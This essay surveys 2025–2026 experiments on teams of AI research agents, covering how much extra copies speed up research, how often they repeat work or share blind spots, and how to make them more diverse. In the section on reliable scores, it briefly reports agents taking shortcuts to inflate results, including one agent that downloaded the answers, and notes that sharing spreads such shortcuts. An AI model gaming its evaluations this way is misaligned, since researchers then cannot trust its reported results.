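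Wang and colleagues ran teams of more than ten agents on four tasks, and on all four, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. Splitting the 100 agents into teams of ten raised scores by 8% to 30%. On two tasks, the single team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents who never communicated. But each task was run only once or twice at these sizes. The largest teams also wrote thousands of posts, and their forum's index listed only the newest 100 and those a member hadn't read. A better forum might have prevented some of the drop in scores.

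The normal model of the best draw explains why small teams won. On average, the best of ten results scores about 0.97 standard deviations lower than the best of 100. On the network task, working in a team of ten raised the average score from 52.1 to 79.0, or about 2.3 standard deviations, which more than made up for that loss. A single team of 100 produces only one result, so there is nothing to choose from. For nine of the 12 tasks, the model correctly predicted whether teams would beat independent agents.

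Large teams may also settle on one solution too early, as Brackbill and Centola's data scientists did. In one run with nine agents on the groundwater task, one agent submitted a new solution and six of the other eight resubmitted it within ten minutes. Eight of the nine finished with the same score. Separate teams can't copy each other, so they continue to pursue different solutions.

Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager agent that assigned work to the other nine agents and collected their reports. On all three tasks for which they report results, the managed teams did worse than both ordinary teams and independent agents. The best of ten managed teams scored 68.4 on the groundwater task, below the ordinary teams' average of 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager, but they also lost the forum and couldn't see each other's findings, so the test can't separate the effect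 of having a manager from the effect of losing that shared information.

Teams had a smaller advantage with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A team adds little when a lone agent already does well on a task. Across eight of the tasks, DeepSeek's teams won clearly on two, tied on three, and won on another by a margin that shrank from 11% to 2%. They were slightly behind on the other two, including the Lean proof, where Qwen's teams had gained the most.

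### What agents gain from sharing

Sharing helped even more in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026). Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 played 25 unfamiliar puzzle games and had to work out the rules and the goal themselves. Three agents with a shared log completed as many games as 13 independent agents, and five completed as many as 33. In one game, all 64 lone agents failed, but teams of five succeeded in 65% of trials.

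The result depends on four of the 25 games, because neither teams nor lone agents completed any of the others. Park and colleagues also told team members to choose different approaches before starting, so the gain comes partly from dividing the work.

Agents working as a team can build on parts of each other's work, which best-of-N doesn't allow. In another of Park and colleagues' tasks, a team of four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had 96 hours to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The team's best program took up 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best by an independent agent and 2,461 for the best known human one. One member had written a 1,993-byte program when the team's best was 1,970, and its design would have been a failed attempt if the agents had worked separately. Instead, part of that design, combined with a teammate's, led to the final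 version.

Sharing takes effort before it helps. In the puzzle games, independent agents were ahead of agents that shared until each had produced about 400,000 tokens. In two games where teams normally did well, Park and colleagues made five agents split the number of moves that one agent usually gets. The team then did worse than a lone agent with the same total.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) gives similar evidence from machine learning. The paper tested Meta's system of the same name on 30 past Kaggle competitions, in which people had competed to build the most accurate predictive model. Up to eight agents, each with its own GPU, repeatedly chose an earlier solution from a shared collection and tried to improve it or combine it with another. After 72 hours, one agent had an average percentile rank of 63.5 among the original entrants, and eight agents had 76.0. Eight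 agents that always started from scratch reached only 65.2. They improved faster than the lone agent at first but then almost stopped improving.

Sharing findings can also make results worse. In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had four agents write fast GPU kernels, using two OpenAI models. Seven combinations of task and model produced working kernels. In five of them, agents that shared findings produced a faster final kernel than independent agents did, but in the other two their kernel took 13% and 31% longer to run. When the agents also had specialised roles, their kernels were the fastest in all seven cases, taking 2% to 28% less time than those of independent agents. Roles may help by keeping agents on different lines of work while they share results. Zhou and colleagues didn't repeat the runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

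### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Whether extra agents help depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. They kept the total amount of compute the same, so each member of a team had less than the single agent.

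| Type of task | Change in average score, worst to best kind of team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web browsing | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Software engineering | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

In financial analysis, different agents could look through news, company filings and other sources at the same time. Planning in Minecraft is mostly serial work. To make a wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took no time and everyone could see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages used much of the budget.

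Kim and colleagues found fewer problems with coordinators than Wang and colleagues did. Teams with a coordinator gained the most in financial analysis (81%), but teams whose members talked directly to each other gained 75%. Agents that did not communicate did worst in planning. That result is weak evidence about best-of-N, because the system joined the agents' answers together instead of choosing the best one.

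Teams also tended to do worse than a lone agent when the lone agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. This fits the smaller gains that Wang and colleagues saw with a stronger model. However, the threshold is only a rough guide, because Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains just over a third of the variation in scores. The AI models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also about a year old, and newer ones may waste less effort on coordination.

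These experiments test whether several agents use a fixed budget better than one. They can't give a value of λ, because adding agents didn't increase the total amount of work.

### More agents or more hours

A laboratory with a fixed number of GPU-hours can run many agents briefly or a few for longer. If λ is at most 1 and agents stay equally productive over time, running one agent for longer should work at least as well as splitting the same time among several, but in practice it often works worse.

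On Wang and colleagues' network task, a lone agent averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. When two agents worked separately for six hours each, the same total time, the better of their scores averaged 57.6. Two agents that could talk to each other scored 57.4, so with two agents the gain came from having a second attempt. Longer runs also had limited benefit on *ResearchGym* (2026), a set of AI research tasks, where results typically stopped improving after about nine hours and agents spent more of the remaining time on debugging, retries and repeats of similar experiments.

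Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason for the slowdown in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*. As an agent's record of everything it has tried grows, the agent makes smaller changes and reasons less about each one. In a task from a programming contest, a lone agent's edits shrank from about 100 lines to a few.

Tan and colleagues compared one agent with four that shared the same total budget, and ran each setup three times. In the contest task, the four agents scored 21% higher on average. They also did 10% better on an optimisation problem and wrote a kernel that needed 14% fewer steps. They did no better than the single agent on nanochat, where agents try to improve the training of a small language model.

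Part of the advantage of four agents may come from starting with four empty records. To test this, Tan and colleagues took agents that had stopped improving on the contest task and deleted everything except their best solution. Over the next 30 attempts, a lone agent reset in this way improved by 4.5% at about half the cost of one that kept its record, which improved by 1.6%. A reset team of four improved by 9.2%, compared with 1.4% for a team that kept its records. A team that was reset three times during its run did best on all four tasks, including nanochat. A study that compares a group with one agent that is never reset will therefore overstate the benefit of parallel work.

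Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to AIRA2's results that gives the percentile rank P for any number of agents N and hours t:

P = 100 · g/(g + 1), where g = 0.973 · log(2.631t + 1) · log(4.854N + 1)

The logarithms are to base 10. The rank rises with both N and t but never reaches 100, and each doubling of either one eventually adds less. The formula fits closely (R² = 0.98). After 24 hours, it predicts a rank of 57 for one agent (56.8 measured) and 74 for eight (71.8 measured).

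For a fixed budget of C GPU-hours, P is highest when N is about √(0.54 · C). With 192 GPU-hours, the best choice is 10 agents for about 19 hours, and with four times that budget, it is 20 agents for about 38 hours. The best number of agents and the best running time therefore grow in equal proportion as the budget increases.

The data support this rule less than the close fit suggests. Agents and hours enter the formula in the same way, so the square root would appear whatever the results had been. The experiments determine only the constant, 0.54, and they used at most eight agents. The constant also changes with the model. After a new fit for Gemini 3.1, the formula's optimum for the same 192 GPU-hours is only four agents running for 48 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say that the benefit of more agents is specific to their system, in which agents never have to wait for each other.

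### From results to λ

The cleanest way to measure λ is to compare how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same result. In the Jones equation, N researchers reach it N^λ times as fast as one researcher, whatever the value of β.

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied the number of agents working with robots. Each agent controlled one robot, wrote code to improve the robot's skill at a task, tested the code and shared it with the other agents. Increasing the number of robots from one to eight cut the time needed to master pushing a T-shaped block into position from about five hours to two, which implies a λ of 0.44. The time needed to master inserting pins into holes fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes, which implies a λ of at least 0.39.

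Coordination explains some of this loss. In the larger groups, agents spent more time summarising each other's work and less time running their robots. The number of tokens needed to succeed rose much faster than the time fell, so a λ based on tokens instead of robots would be lower still.

Most of the other experiments report a score after a fixed time, which can be very misleading. Eight AIRA2 agents had passed one agent's 24-hour rank by three hours, so they were at least eight times as fast, which implies a λ of at least 1. But after 24 hours their rank was 26% higher than the single agent's, which would imply a λ of 0.11 if rank measured progress.

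The two answers differ so much because a percentile rank can't exceed 100 and each further point requires beating stronger competitors, so a group can work much faster and still gain only a few points. A λ calculated from a bounded score therefore reflects both the loss from parallel work and how close the score is to its maximum, and it falls as the task gets easier. Park and colleagues' puzzle games show this within a single experiment. Between teams of three and five, the share of trials that came within five levels of finishing a game rose by 21%, which would imply a λ of 0.38, while the share that finished it rose by 74%, which would imply a λ of 1.08.

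The Lean proof avoids most of this problem because its score, the percentage of gaps that agents filled, starts at zero and stayed well below 100%. A lone agent filled 3.5% of the gaps on average, the best of 100 independent agents filled 19.0%, and the best of ten teams filled 54.8%. The last gaps are probably the hardest, which would make the implied λ too low. For independent agents, λ is also too low because best-of-N scoring ignores gaps that only the other agents filled.

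| Experiment | Number of agents | Basis | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENPIRE, pushing a block | 1 to 8 | Time to succeed | 0.44 |
| ENPIRE, inserting pins | 1 to 8 | Time to succeed | at least 0.39 |
| AIRA2 | 1 to 8 | Time to reach one agent's 3-hour rank | 0.70 |
| AIRA2 | 1 to 8 | Time to reach one agent's 24-hour rank | 1.1 |
| AIRA2 | 1 to 8 | Time to reach one agent's 72-hour rank | 1.35 |
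| Lean proof, independent agents | 1 to 100 | Gaps filled in 12 hours | 0.37 |
| Lean proof, teams of ten | 1 to 100 | Gaps filled in 12 hours | 0.60 |

The AIRA2 values come from the fitted formula, and those above 1 probably reflect the lone agent's weakness more than the group's strength. A lone agent can get stuck on one kind of solution, so it takes far longer than expected to reach a high rank. If it could start afresh, as in Tan and colleagues' experiment, the group's advantage would probably shrink. It is also unclear how much the last four agents added. After 24 hours, four agents had a measured rank of 71.2 and eight had 71.8, a difference much smaller than the margin of error.

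The groups in these three studies consisted of copies of one model, so the exponents already reflect any loss from the copies' similarity. They range from about 0.4 to above 1, partly because the agents worked together in different ways. On the Lean proof, the same hundred agents had a λ of 0.37 or 0.60 depending on whether they shared their findings.

### Reliable scores and enough equipment

These gains depend on reliable scores. In most of Hambardzumyan and colleagues' tests, a separate program scored solutions on data that the agents never saw. When eight agents scored their own solutions instead, errors and lucky results misled their search. They reached a rank of 56.8 after 24 hours, the same as one agent achieved with the separate program, and were no further ahead after 72 hours. Similarly, Park and colleagues found that two agents who could talk did no better than two independent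 ones on command-line tasks, where the agents often couldn't tell which of their partial solutions was better.

Cheating can also raise a score. On a separate set of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues checked the code and found possible shortcuts in five of those. In one, an agent had downloaded the answers. Adding agents gives a group more chances to find such a shortcut, and once one agent finds it, sharing spreads it to the rest.

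In the studies that yield a value of λ, the amount of equipment grew with the number of agents. AIRA2 gave each agent its own GPU, and ENPIRE gave each one its own robot. In Wang and colleagues' study, a single team of 100 agents needed 140 GPUs at once for one kernel task. These values of λ therefore exclude any loss from sharing scarce equipment.

The tasks were also short, from an hour to four days, and the researchers set the goal in advance. In a longer project, early results could open up new lines of work for extra agents, which would raise λ. But longer experiments would also add serial work, which would lower λ.

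No group in these experiments had more than about a hundred agents, whereas OpenAI used 10,000 on its list of open problems in September 2026. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of going beyond a hundred may depend on how the agents are organized. By that size, groups sharing one forum were already getting worse, while separate teams of ten were still improving on most tasks. Ten thousand agents could form a thousand such teams, but if only the best result counted, most teams would add very little.

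## How often copies of one AI model repeat each other's work

Ten agents that achieve only twice as much as one may have repeated each other's work, or done different work that nobody could combine. Researchers have to read the agents' logs and count the repeats to tell which happened. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) did this in *AUTOSCIENTISTS* for six copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that worked on nanochat. The six agents had 50 five-minute training runs between them and couldn't see each other's results. Within their first two runs, five of the six found the same improvement, halving the amount of text that the model processes between updates. About a third of the 50 runs were duplicates.

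In the random-choice model, that share of repeats corresponds to a marginal λ of about 0.63. But the agents weren't choosing at random: they repeated each other at the start, when one change was much better than the alternatives, and those that got past that stage went in separate directions. A longer run might therefore have had a smaller share of duplicates.

Going in separate directions caused a different problem, because the agents ended up with incompatible programs and couldn't combine their improvements. In Gao and colleagues' full system, six agents run experiments and three others propose them. All nine share a log of results, including failures. They also criticise proposals before anyone runs them and regroup into new teams when progress stalls. The table compares this system with simpler arrangements. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte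 of text, and every run started from 0.998.

| Arrangement | Best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Isolated agents | 0.9833 |
| Fixed teams, set in advance | 0.9833 |
| Shared records but no discussion | 0.9814 |
| Teams that the agents formed and then kept | 0.9806 |
| One agent | 0.9790 |
| Full system | 0.9777 |

The isolated agents did worse than one agent that ran all 50 experiments itself. The full system's advantage over the lone agent is less clear, because the lone agent's score falls within the range of three runs of the system (0.9777 to 0.9795). The advantage was clearer later on, when both started from the system's best program. The system then found seven further improvements in 93 experiments, while the lone agent found none in 100.

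Isolation did more harm on some tasks than on others. On a task about communication between cells, isolated agents scored 0.435 and the full system scored 0.924. On a task that involved predicting which drugs block an ion channel in the heart, isolated agents scored 0.853. Gao and colleagues list 0.867 for the full system, but its average over three runs was also 0.853.

### When every agent meets the same bug

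Agents sometimes repeat each other's work because the task leaves them nothing else to do. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file before starting, and if two agents claimed the same task, the software made the second choose another. This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of unrelated tests, because each agent could work on a different one.

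Running agents in parallel stopped helping when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' new compiler only for the rest. The agents then hit different bugs in different files.

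In the random-choice model's terms, the number of available projects had fallen to one, and Carlini raised it again. The agents' similarity probably mattered little here, because sixteen very different human programmers would also have hit the first bug that stopped the kernel from compiling.

Other repeats are easier to avoid. AIDE is an agent that builds predictive models by exploring a branching tree of programs. Each branch normally has no record of errors in the others, so one branch after another can use a setting that a software library no longer accepts, sometimes dozens of times in a single run. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) gave every branch a shared list of known bugs and fixes before it wrote any code. Repeat encounters with bugs fell from 46% to 7.8%, and the share of programs that ran without error rose from 55% to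 79%.

Results also improved. Over 90 runs on nine data-science competitions, AIDE scored in the top 10% of human entrants 22 times without the list and 38 times with it. A second agent, ML-Master, improved from 18 times to 29. The list may not account for all of the improvement, because Au and colleagues also added rules that abandon a branch when its program times out or produces no output.

Sharing notes doesn't always keep agents from repeating each other's work. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined a log from CORAL, a system in which agents choose their own experiments and share what they learn. The task was to rewrite a software library in assembly language. Two agents started from the same program, built the same feature and got the same score. They then overlapped on the next feature, even though one had posted a note claiming it. A single log can't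 show how often such overlap happens.

### Runs that settle in a few regions

Two agents can also repeat each other's approach without writing the same program. In *FORK-AND-FLUSH*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran one agent eight times on the same programming contest problem. Each run improved for a while and then levelled off, at scores from 68.3 to 100.

To see whether the runs had tried different things, Cai and colleagues had a language model describe what each program did, so that similar wording in the code wouldn't count. The model then judged, for three descriptions at a time, which of two was closer to the third. They used these judgments to map the programs, with similar ones close together. The eight runs formed five clusters, which they call idea basins, and later programs mostly stayed near earlier ones from the same run.

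The map seems to reflect a real pattern in the judgments. Across five tasks, it correctly predicted 85% of the judgments that Cai and colleagues had not used to draw it, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of clusters is less certain, because their clustering method requires choosing that number beforehand.

If we take the five basins at face value, some of the eight runs duplicated another's general approach. Eight random choices among seven equally likely basins would reach five of them on average. If there were only seven, a hundred runs would find them all, and almost all of the extra runs would repeat approaches already found. But eight runs are far too few to estimate the total number of basins with any confidence, and some basins may be much harder to reach than others.

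### Fifteen agents and one faulty crystal

Agents that work in visibly different ways can still reach the same wrong answer. Kim (2026), in *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, gave 16 copies of one AI system a week to search a database of 12,499 metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals, for the one that could store and release the most methane. No two agents began with the same sequence of five actions. Some built a statistical model to pick promising candidates, while others ran quick, rough simulations of as many crystals as possible. The agents reported screening between 106 and 5,006 crystals each.

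Fifteen of the 16 agents named the same crystal as the best, and all 15 were wrong. The real material has ions between its layers. Curators had removed them from the database entry along with the solvent, leaving empty space that the simulation treated as room for methane. The remaining agent avoided the mistake only because it never examined that entry.

At least ten agents noticed something odd about the crystal, such as its very low density or exposed copper atoms, but took these features as explanations for its excellent performance. Kim had also required eight of the 16 agents to pass a series of checks, including a repeat of their final calculation. All eight repeated it, compared with one of the other eight, but the repeat used the same faulty entry and gave the same wrong answer.

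Although the agents used diverse methods, their errors were almost perfectly correlated, so agreement among all 15 was hardly better evidence than one agent's answer. Kim had no human teams for comparison. An experienced chemist might have looked for missing ions, which are a documented problem in such databases, but people who trusted the same database could have made the same mistake.

The agents also overlapped in what they got right, though much less. Kim ranked valid crystals with a separate calculation, and each of the top nine appeared in at least one agent's report. Individual agents reported only a few of them, and those that used the most successful strategy averaged 2.4 of the top ten. If a typical agent found two, 16 agents together found 4.5 times as many, which implies a λ of about 0.54. The true value may be lower, because agents didn't have to list their runners-up, so some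 may have found more good crystals than they reported.

### How many different ideas a model has

Repetition begins when agents decide what to try, before they run any experiments. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) made the best-known early measurement in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They had a language model generate 4,000 short research ideas on each of several topics, then used software to remove ideas that were too similar to an earlier one. About 200 of each 4,000, or 5%, were left.

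People seem to repeat ideas much less. If Kornish and Ulrich's estimate for one of their groups of students is right, 4,000 ideas from such people would include about 1,800 distinct ones. The comparison is loose, since the students were inventing consumer products and human raters judged the similarity of their ideas, but the gap is probably too large to be only a matter of measurement. Small samples can make a repetitive model look highly creative. A model with only 200 equally likely ideas would produce about ten distinct ones in its first ten attempts.

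Tang and Yang's finding that agents' ideas are more concentrated than human papers suggests that the problem persists in newer systems.

The largest test so far is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a study by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues that Maier (2026) describes in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For 12 weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories shared a chat system and a server for their papers. About two-thirds of the agents used Claude models. People chose the topics and set the budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

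The agents' largest line of research was continual learning, or training a model on new material without making it forget the old. Of their 125 main studies on it, 20% introduced something new, such as a method, benchmark or phenomenon, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. Only 11% of the agents' studies proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one, compared with 76% of the human papers. Most of the agents' other studies diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves.

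This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the human papers had all been good enough for leading conferences, while the agents' studies had not been selected that way. When two Gemini models rated 202 agent papers against ordinary human preprints from the same months, the human papers scored only 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale. Studies can also lack novelty without duplicating each other, since 125 agents could diagnose 125 different small problems. Controlled trials in the same study provide more direct evidence of crowding. When agents could see each other's scores, they gathered around an early leader instead of exploring, much like Brackbill and Centola's data scientists.

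The agents were better at correcting mistakes. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected claims they had not yet published, making 32 such corrections in total. Agents' reviews of each other's work were useful mainly when the reviewers ran the code. Agents that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. When one agent turned reviewers' criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data, 77 of the 156 major criticisms overturned the study's main conclusion. Maier adds that many agents shared blind spots because they ran on the same families of models, which limits what such reviewers can catch, however many there are.

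### Which remedies work

The simplest way to reduce duplication is to share records of what others have tried. Au and colleagues' list of bugs worked well because a bug has a clear description and a known fix. A research direction is harder to record. In Gao and colleagues' nanochat runs, agents that shared records but couldn't discuss them scored 0.9814, compared with 0.9833 for isolated agents (lower is better). That is about a third of the improvement the full system achieved. Teams still repeated work when a comment from another team would have prevented the repetition. Each figure comes from one run, and the difference is only slightly larger than chance variation could explain.

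Assigning work has larger and better-tested effects. In Zhang and colleagues' own system, an Advisor agent reads a summary of all results and gives each worker a specific experiment. Zhang and colleagues resumed runs from the same saved points with and without these assignments, three times each. Without assignments, workers speeding up a kernel made 10% less progress from one saved point and 46% less from another. Workers rewriting the software library made 84% and 52% less. The logs show that workers without assignments built the same features as each other. The Advisor used less than 0.6% of the tokens.

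With an Advisor, extra workers seem to waste little. Given the same total number of tokens, 15 workers took 15 hours to produce a kernel that ran in 1,107 cycles, while a lone worker took 98 hours to produce one that ran in 1,109. If the 15 workers had repeated much of each other's work, their kernel should have been slower. But they were behind after a quarter of the budget, and may have caught up partly because further improvements were hard to find. On four software projects, 15 workers never produced the best final result.

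Assignments have to change as results come in. When Gao and colleagues fixed the teams in advance, the agents did no better than in isolation. Agents that started with the teams and hypotheses the full system had chosen, but couldn't regroup, still reached only 0.9794. Zhang and colleagues' Advisor avoids this problem by reconsidering every assignment in each round.

Limiting what each worker sees also helps. When Zhang and colleagues let workers read the whole record and each other's current programs, the workers made less progress in every comparison. In one full-length run, workers with this access ended with a kernel that took 1,336 cycles, compared with an average of 1,112 for workers that saw only their own task.

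Fresh starts address a different cause of repetition, the conversation an agent carries with it. Cai and colleagues periodically split an agent into four copies that kept its files but not its conversation, let each copy work for a while, and continued with the best one. They scored each task from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. Over 11 tasks, a lone agent averaged 0.45. Splitting it raised the average to 0.57 when the copies kept the conversation and to 0.71 when they didn't. A lone agent whose conversation was periodically cleared reached 0.55, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on having more copies.

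There is less evidence that mixing different models remedies shared blind spots. In *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026), agents from different model families chose their own directions and built up a shared literature. They obtained new results on five of the problems they tried, including a better lower bound for a problem posed by Paul Erdős. We can't tell what the mixture contributed, because a group of copies of the best model might have done as well.

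Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, two models that both missed a question with four possible answers would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A second model would also not have helped Kim's agents if it had trusted the same database. The agents needed information from outside the database, such as the published crystal structure, which still contains the missing ions.

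## Would identical AI researchers duplicate more or less than people?

Copies of one AI model often repeat each other's work, but repetition is only one of the five losses that λ combines. Copies could repeat each other's work more than people do and still face weaker diminishing returns, if they lost less to training newcomers or hiring weaker recruits.

Trent Kannegieter and Tom Davidson disagreed about this in an exchange over Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI could automate the economy. Davidson's default λ for research was 0.7. Kannegieter argued for a much lower value in *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, citing Sequeira and Neves's average of 0.2 and estimates of 0.02 to 0.13 for machine learning. Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation in the model from 2040 to 2045. The lowest estimates are hard to believe, since at 0.02 a thousand times as many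 researchers would speed up progress by only 15%.

Davidson replied that estimates of λ from human data are too low for AI because they include the effects of rising salaries and falling average talent. Copies of a model are all equally able, however many are run.

### Talent and the cloned engineer

The effect of talent is real but probably modest. If a tenfold expansion lowers average ability by 20%, and λ is 0.6 after adjusting for ability, the λ measured from headcount alone would be 0.54. A thousand times as many people would then progress 42 times as fast, compared with 63 times as fast for a thousand times as many equally able copies. Talent alone could explain the gap between a λ of 0.2 and a λ of 0.7 only if a tenfold expansion lowered average ability by about 80%.

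Defenders of the idea of an intelligence explosion make the same point with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented engineer at a leading laboratory. If her company could duplicate her, it would get more engineers of her ability, whereas hiring as many new engineers would mean accepting weaker and weaker ones. The copies would start with the same training and ideas, but they could retrain and think of new ideas. Critics accept that a few copies might raise output almost in proportion to their number, but they expect a company staffed entirely by Avas to entrench all of her biases, with nobody to notice them.

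Both sides could be right, but about groups of different sizes. Suppose, in the normal model of the best draw, that Ava's attempts are on average one standard deviation better than those of other engineers, and that the other engineers' attempts are independent. If the correlation between the attempts of Ava's copies is 0.5, the best of N copies beats the best of N engineers until N reaches about 1,900. If the correlation is 0.9, the engineers win once N reaches nine.

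### Shared blind spots

Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) gives a medical example. For decades, most researchers blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. Research into a bacterial cause almost stopped, but a few dissenters continued and eventually proved that an infection was the cause.

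Suppose any one researcher had a 90% chance of giving up after reading such a study. If ten researchers judged it independently, there would be a 65% chance that at least one carried on. If ten copies always reached the same verdict, the chance would be 10%, and adding more copies would not raise it.

Shared blind spots lower λ when they reduce the number of projects the group can see. The table uses the random-choice model to compare people who can see 1,000 worthwhile projects with copies that can see only 200 of them.

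| Number of researchers | Projects that people cover | Projects that copies cover |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 181 | 126 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 199 |
| λ between the two sizes | 0.78 | 0.28 |

With central assignment, 200 copies could cover all 200 projects instead of 126, but coordination wouldn't help them find a project that none of them would think of.

Defenders of the cloning argument reply that copies can do different tasks rather than the same one. Five copies of a chatbot can write five different programs, even though asking all five for research ideas may not make the best idea five times as good. This reply works well when the tasks are already known, as when Carlini's agents had hundreds of unrelated compiler tests to fix. It works less well for deciding what to research, because the copies all use the same judgment. And if Ava can't do a tenth of the tasks, adding more copies of her won't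 get those tasks done.

### Making copies differ

Trammell agrees that today's copies are much less diverse than a human team, but expects this to change. Developers can alter a neural network far more easily than anyone can alter a brain, so they could train copies to differ more than people do. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that the benefits of diversity don't depend on anything specifically human. Some agents could follow the evidence cautiously while others pursue unlikely ideas, and one researcher would find it hard to do both at once. They base this on the history of science, studies of human groups, and mathematical models in which people with different methods get stuck at different points.

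*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (2025), which analyses 11,000 agent runs on machine learning tasks, provides some direct evidence that diversity helps agents perform better. When the researchers used prompts to make the agents' initial ideas less varied, performance fell. So prompts can change how diverse agents' ideas are, but this experiment doesn't show that prompts can make copies of an agent as diverse as people.

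Combining several models may not produce the intended diversity either, researchers warn in a study described by The Decoder. According to Clauday's *A new paper says AI research agents make science narrower, not broader*, Tang and Yang's 37,802 research ideas came from six language models but were still more concentrated than human papers.

Giving copies different experience might take fewer resources than training them differently. Two copies that spend a month on different projects end up with different records to draw on, even if their weights never change. But the more their experience differs, the more information they need to share with each other.

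### Sharing knowledge without training newcomers

Copies have a clear advantage when they join a project. Trammell points out that new copies can start with the same weights and context as existing ones, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. In the earlier example, four people had three weeks of work left, and adding four human newcomers stretched it to 3.4 weeks. If the newcomers had instead been copies that already knew the project, and the team had divided the work perfectly, it would have taken a week and a half.

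A commenter on Kannegieter's review, citing Geoffrey Hinton, argued that AI workers can share knowledge almost instantly, so they may resemble one giant researcher more than a crowd of people.

The experiments with agents don't support so strong a claim. Sending a log to every other agent takes almost no time, but each one still has to read it. Xiao and colleagues' agents spent more time keeping up with each other as their groups grew.

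Sharing a context also makes copies more alike. When Cai and colleagues split one agent into four, the copies did better without the original agent's conversation than with it. A laboratory therefore can't get the full benefit of both identical contexts and varied attempts.

### Rival companies

Trammell adds that AI models presumably won't leave a laboratory to found a competitor, and in some growth models, progress is much faster without such departures. But staff who leave also tell their new colleagues what has failed, and if nobody left, those failures would stay secret.

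Kannegieter objected that the rivals already exist. Even if each company's copies act as one giant researcher, Microsoft and Google won't merge theirs, and neither will Apple and Huawei. The United States and China also duplicate some research for national security reasons. Another commenter, Daniel, replied that secretive rivals are normal in many industries, so they give no reason to expect a lower λ in AI than elsewhere. Kannegieter accepted that these factors were not unique to AI but maintained that hype attracts more investors who can't tell good projects from hopeless ones. Daniel granted this but doubted that it would change the forecasts much.

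Rivalry lowers λ by an amount that depends on whether the number of rivals grows. The two secretive laboratories with 50 researchers each covered about 75 of 100 projects between them. With five researchers each, they would cover just under 10, so λ is 0.89 as both grow from five to 50. For the same growth in total researchers, from 10 to 100, λ would be 1 in a single company and about 0.82 if all the researchers chose independently.

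### Fewer copies that think faster

A company can also use its computing power to run fewer copies at a higher speed. A researcher who thinks 100 times as fast does 100 times as much without having to divide the work with anyone. If N copies each think s times as fast as a person, and nothing else holds them back, their rate of progress relative to one person is

s · N^λ

At λ = 0.5, 10,000 copies at normal speed progress as fast as one researcher at 100 times normal speed. A hundred copies at 100 times normal speed do as much total thinking as the 10,000, but progress ten times as fast.

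| λ | 10,000 copies at normal speed | 100 copies at 100 times normal speed | Advantage of the faster copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.3 | 251 | 40 times |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 1,585 | 3,981 | 2.5 times |

Davidson used this trade-off in replying to Kannegieter. If λ is very low, running fewer copies faster achieves far more than adding copies. The advantage shrinks if faster copies use more computing power for the same amount of thinking. It disappears if they use 100 times as much at λ = 0.5, or about three times as much at λ = 0.8.

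The calculation also assumes that experiments speed up as much as thinking does. If a person alternates between a day of thinking and an experiment that takes a day, a copy that thinks 100 times as fast still needs just over a day for each round, so it is only about twice as fast as the person. Faster thinking doesn't shorten the serial work in an experiment such as a training run.

In one estimate from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable copies that each think 30 times as fast, while its computing power for experiments stays fixed. If λ is 0.6 for the number of copies, and labour and experiments are equally important, the extra copies make software progress 2.8 times as fast. The extra speed multiplies that by 5.5, making progress about 15 times as fast overall. If progress depended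 on labour alone, it would be about 230 times as fast.

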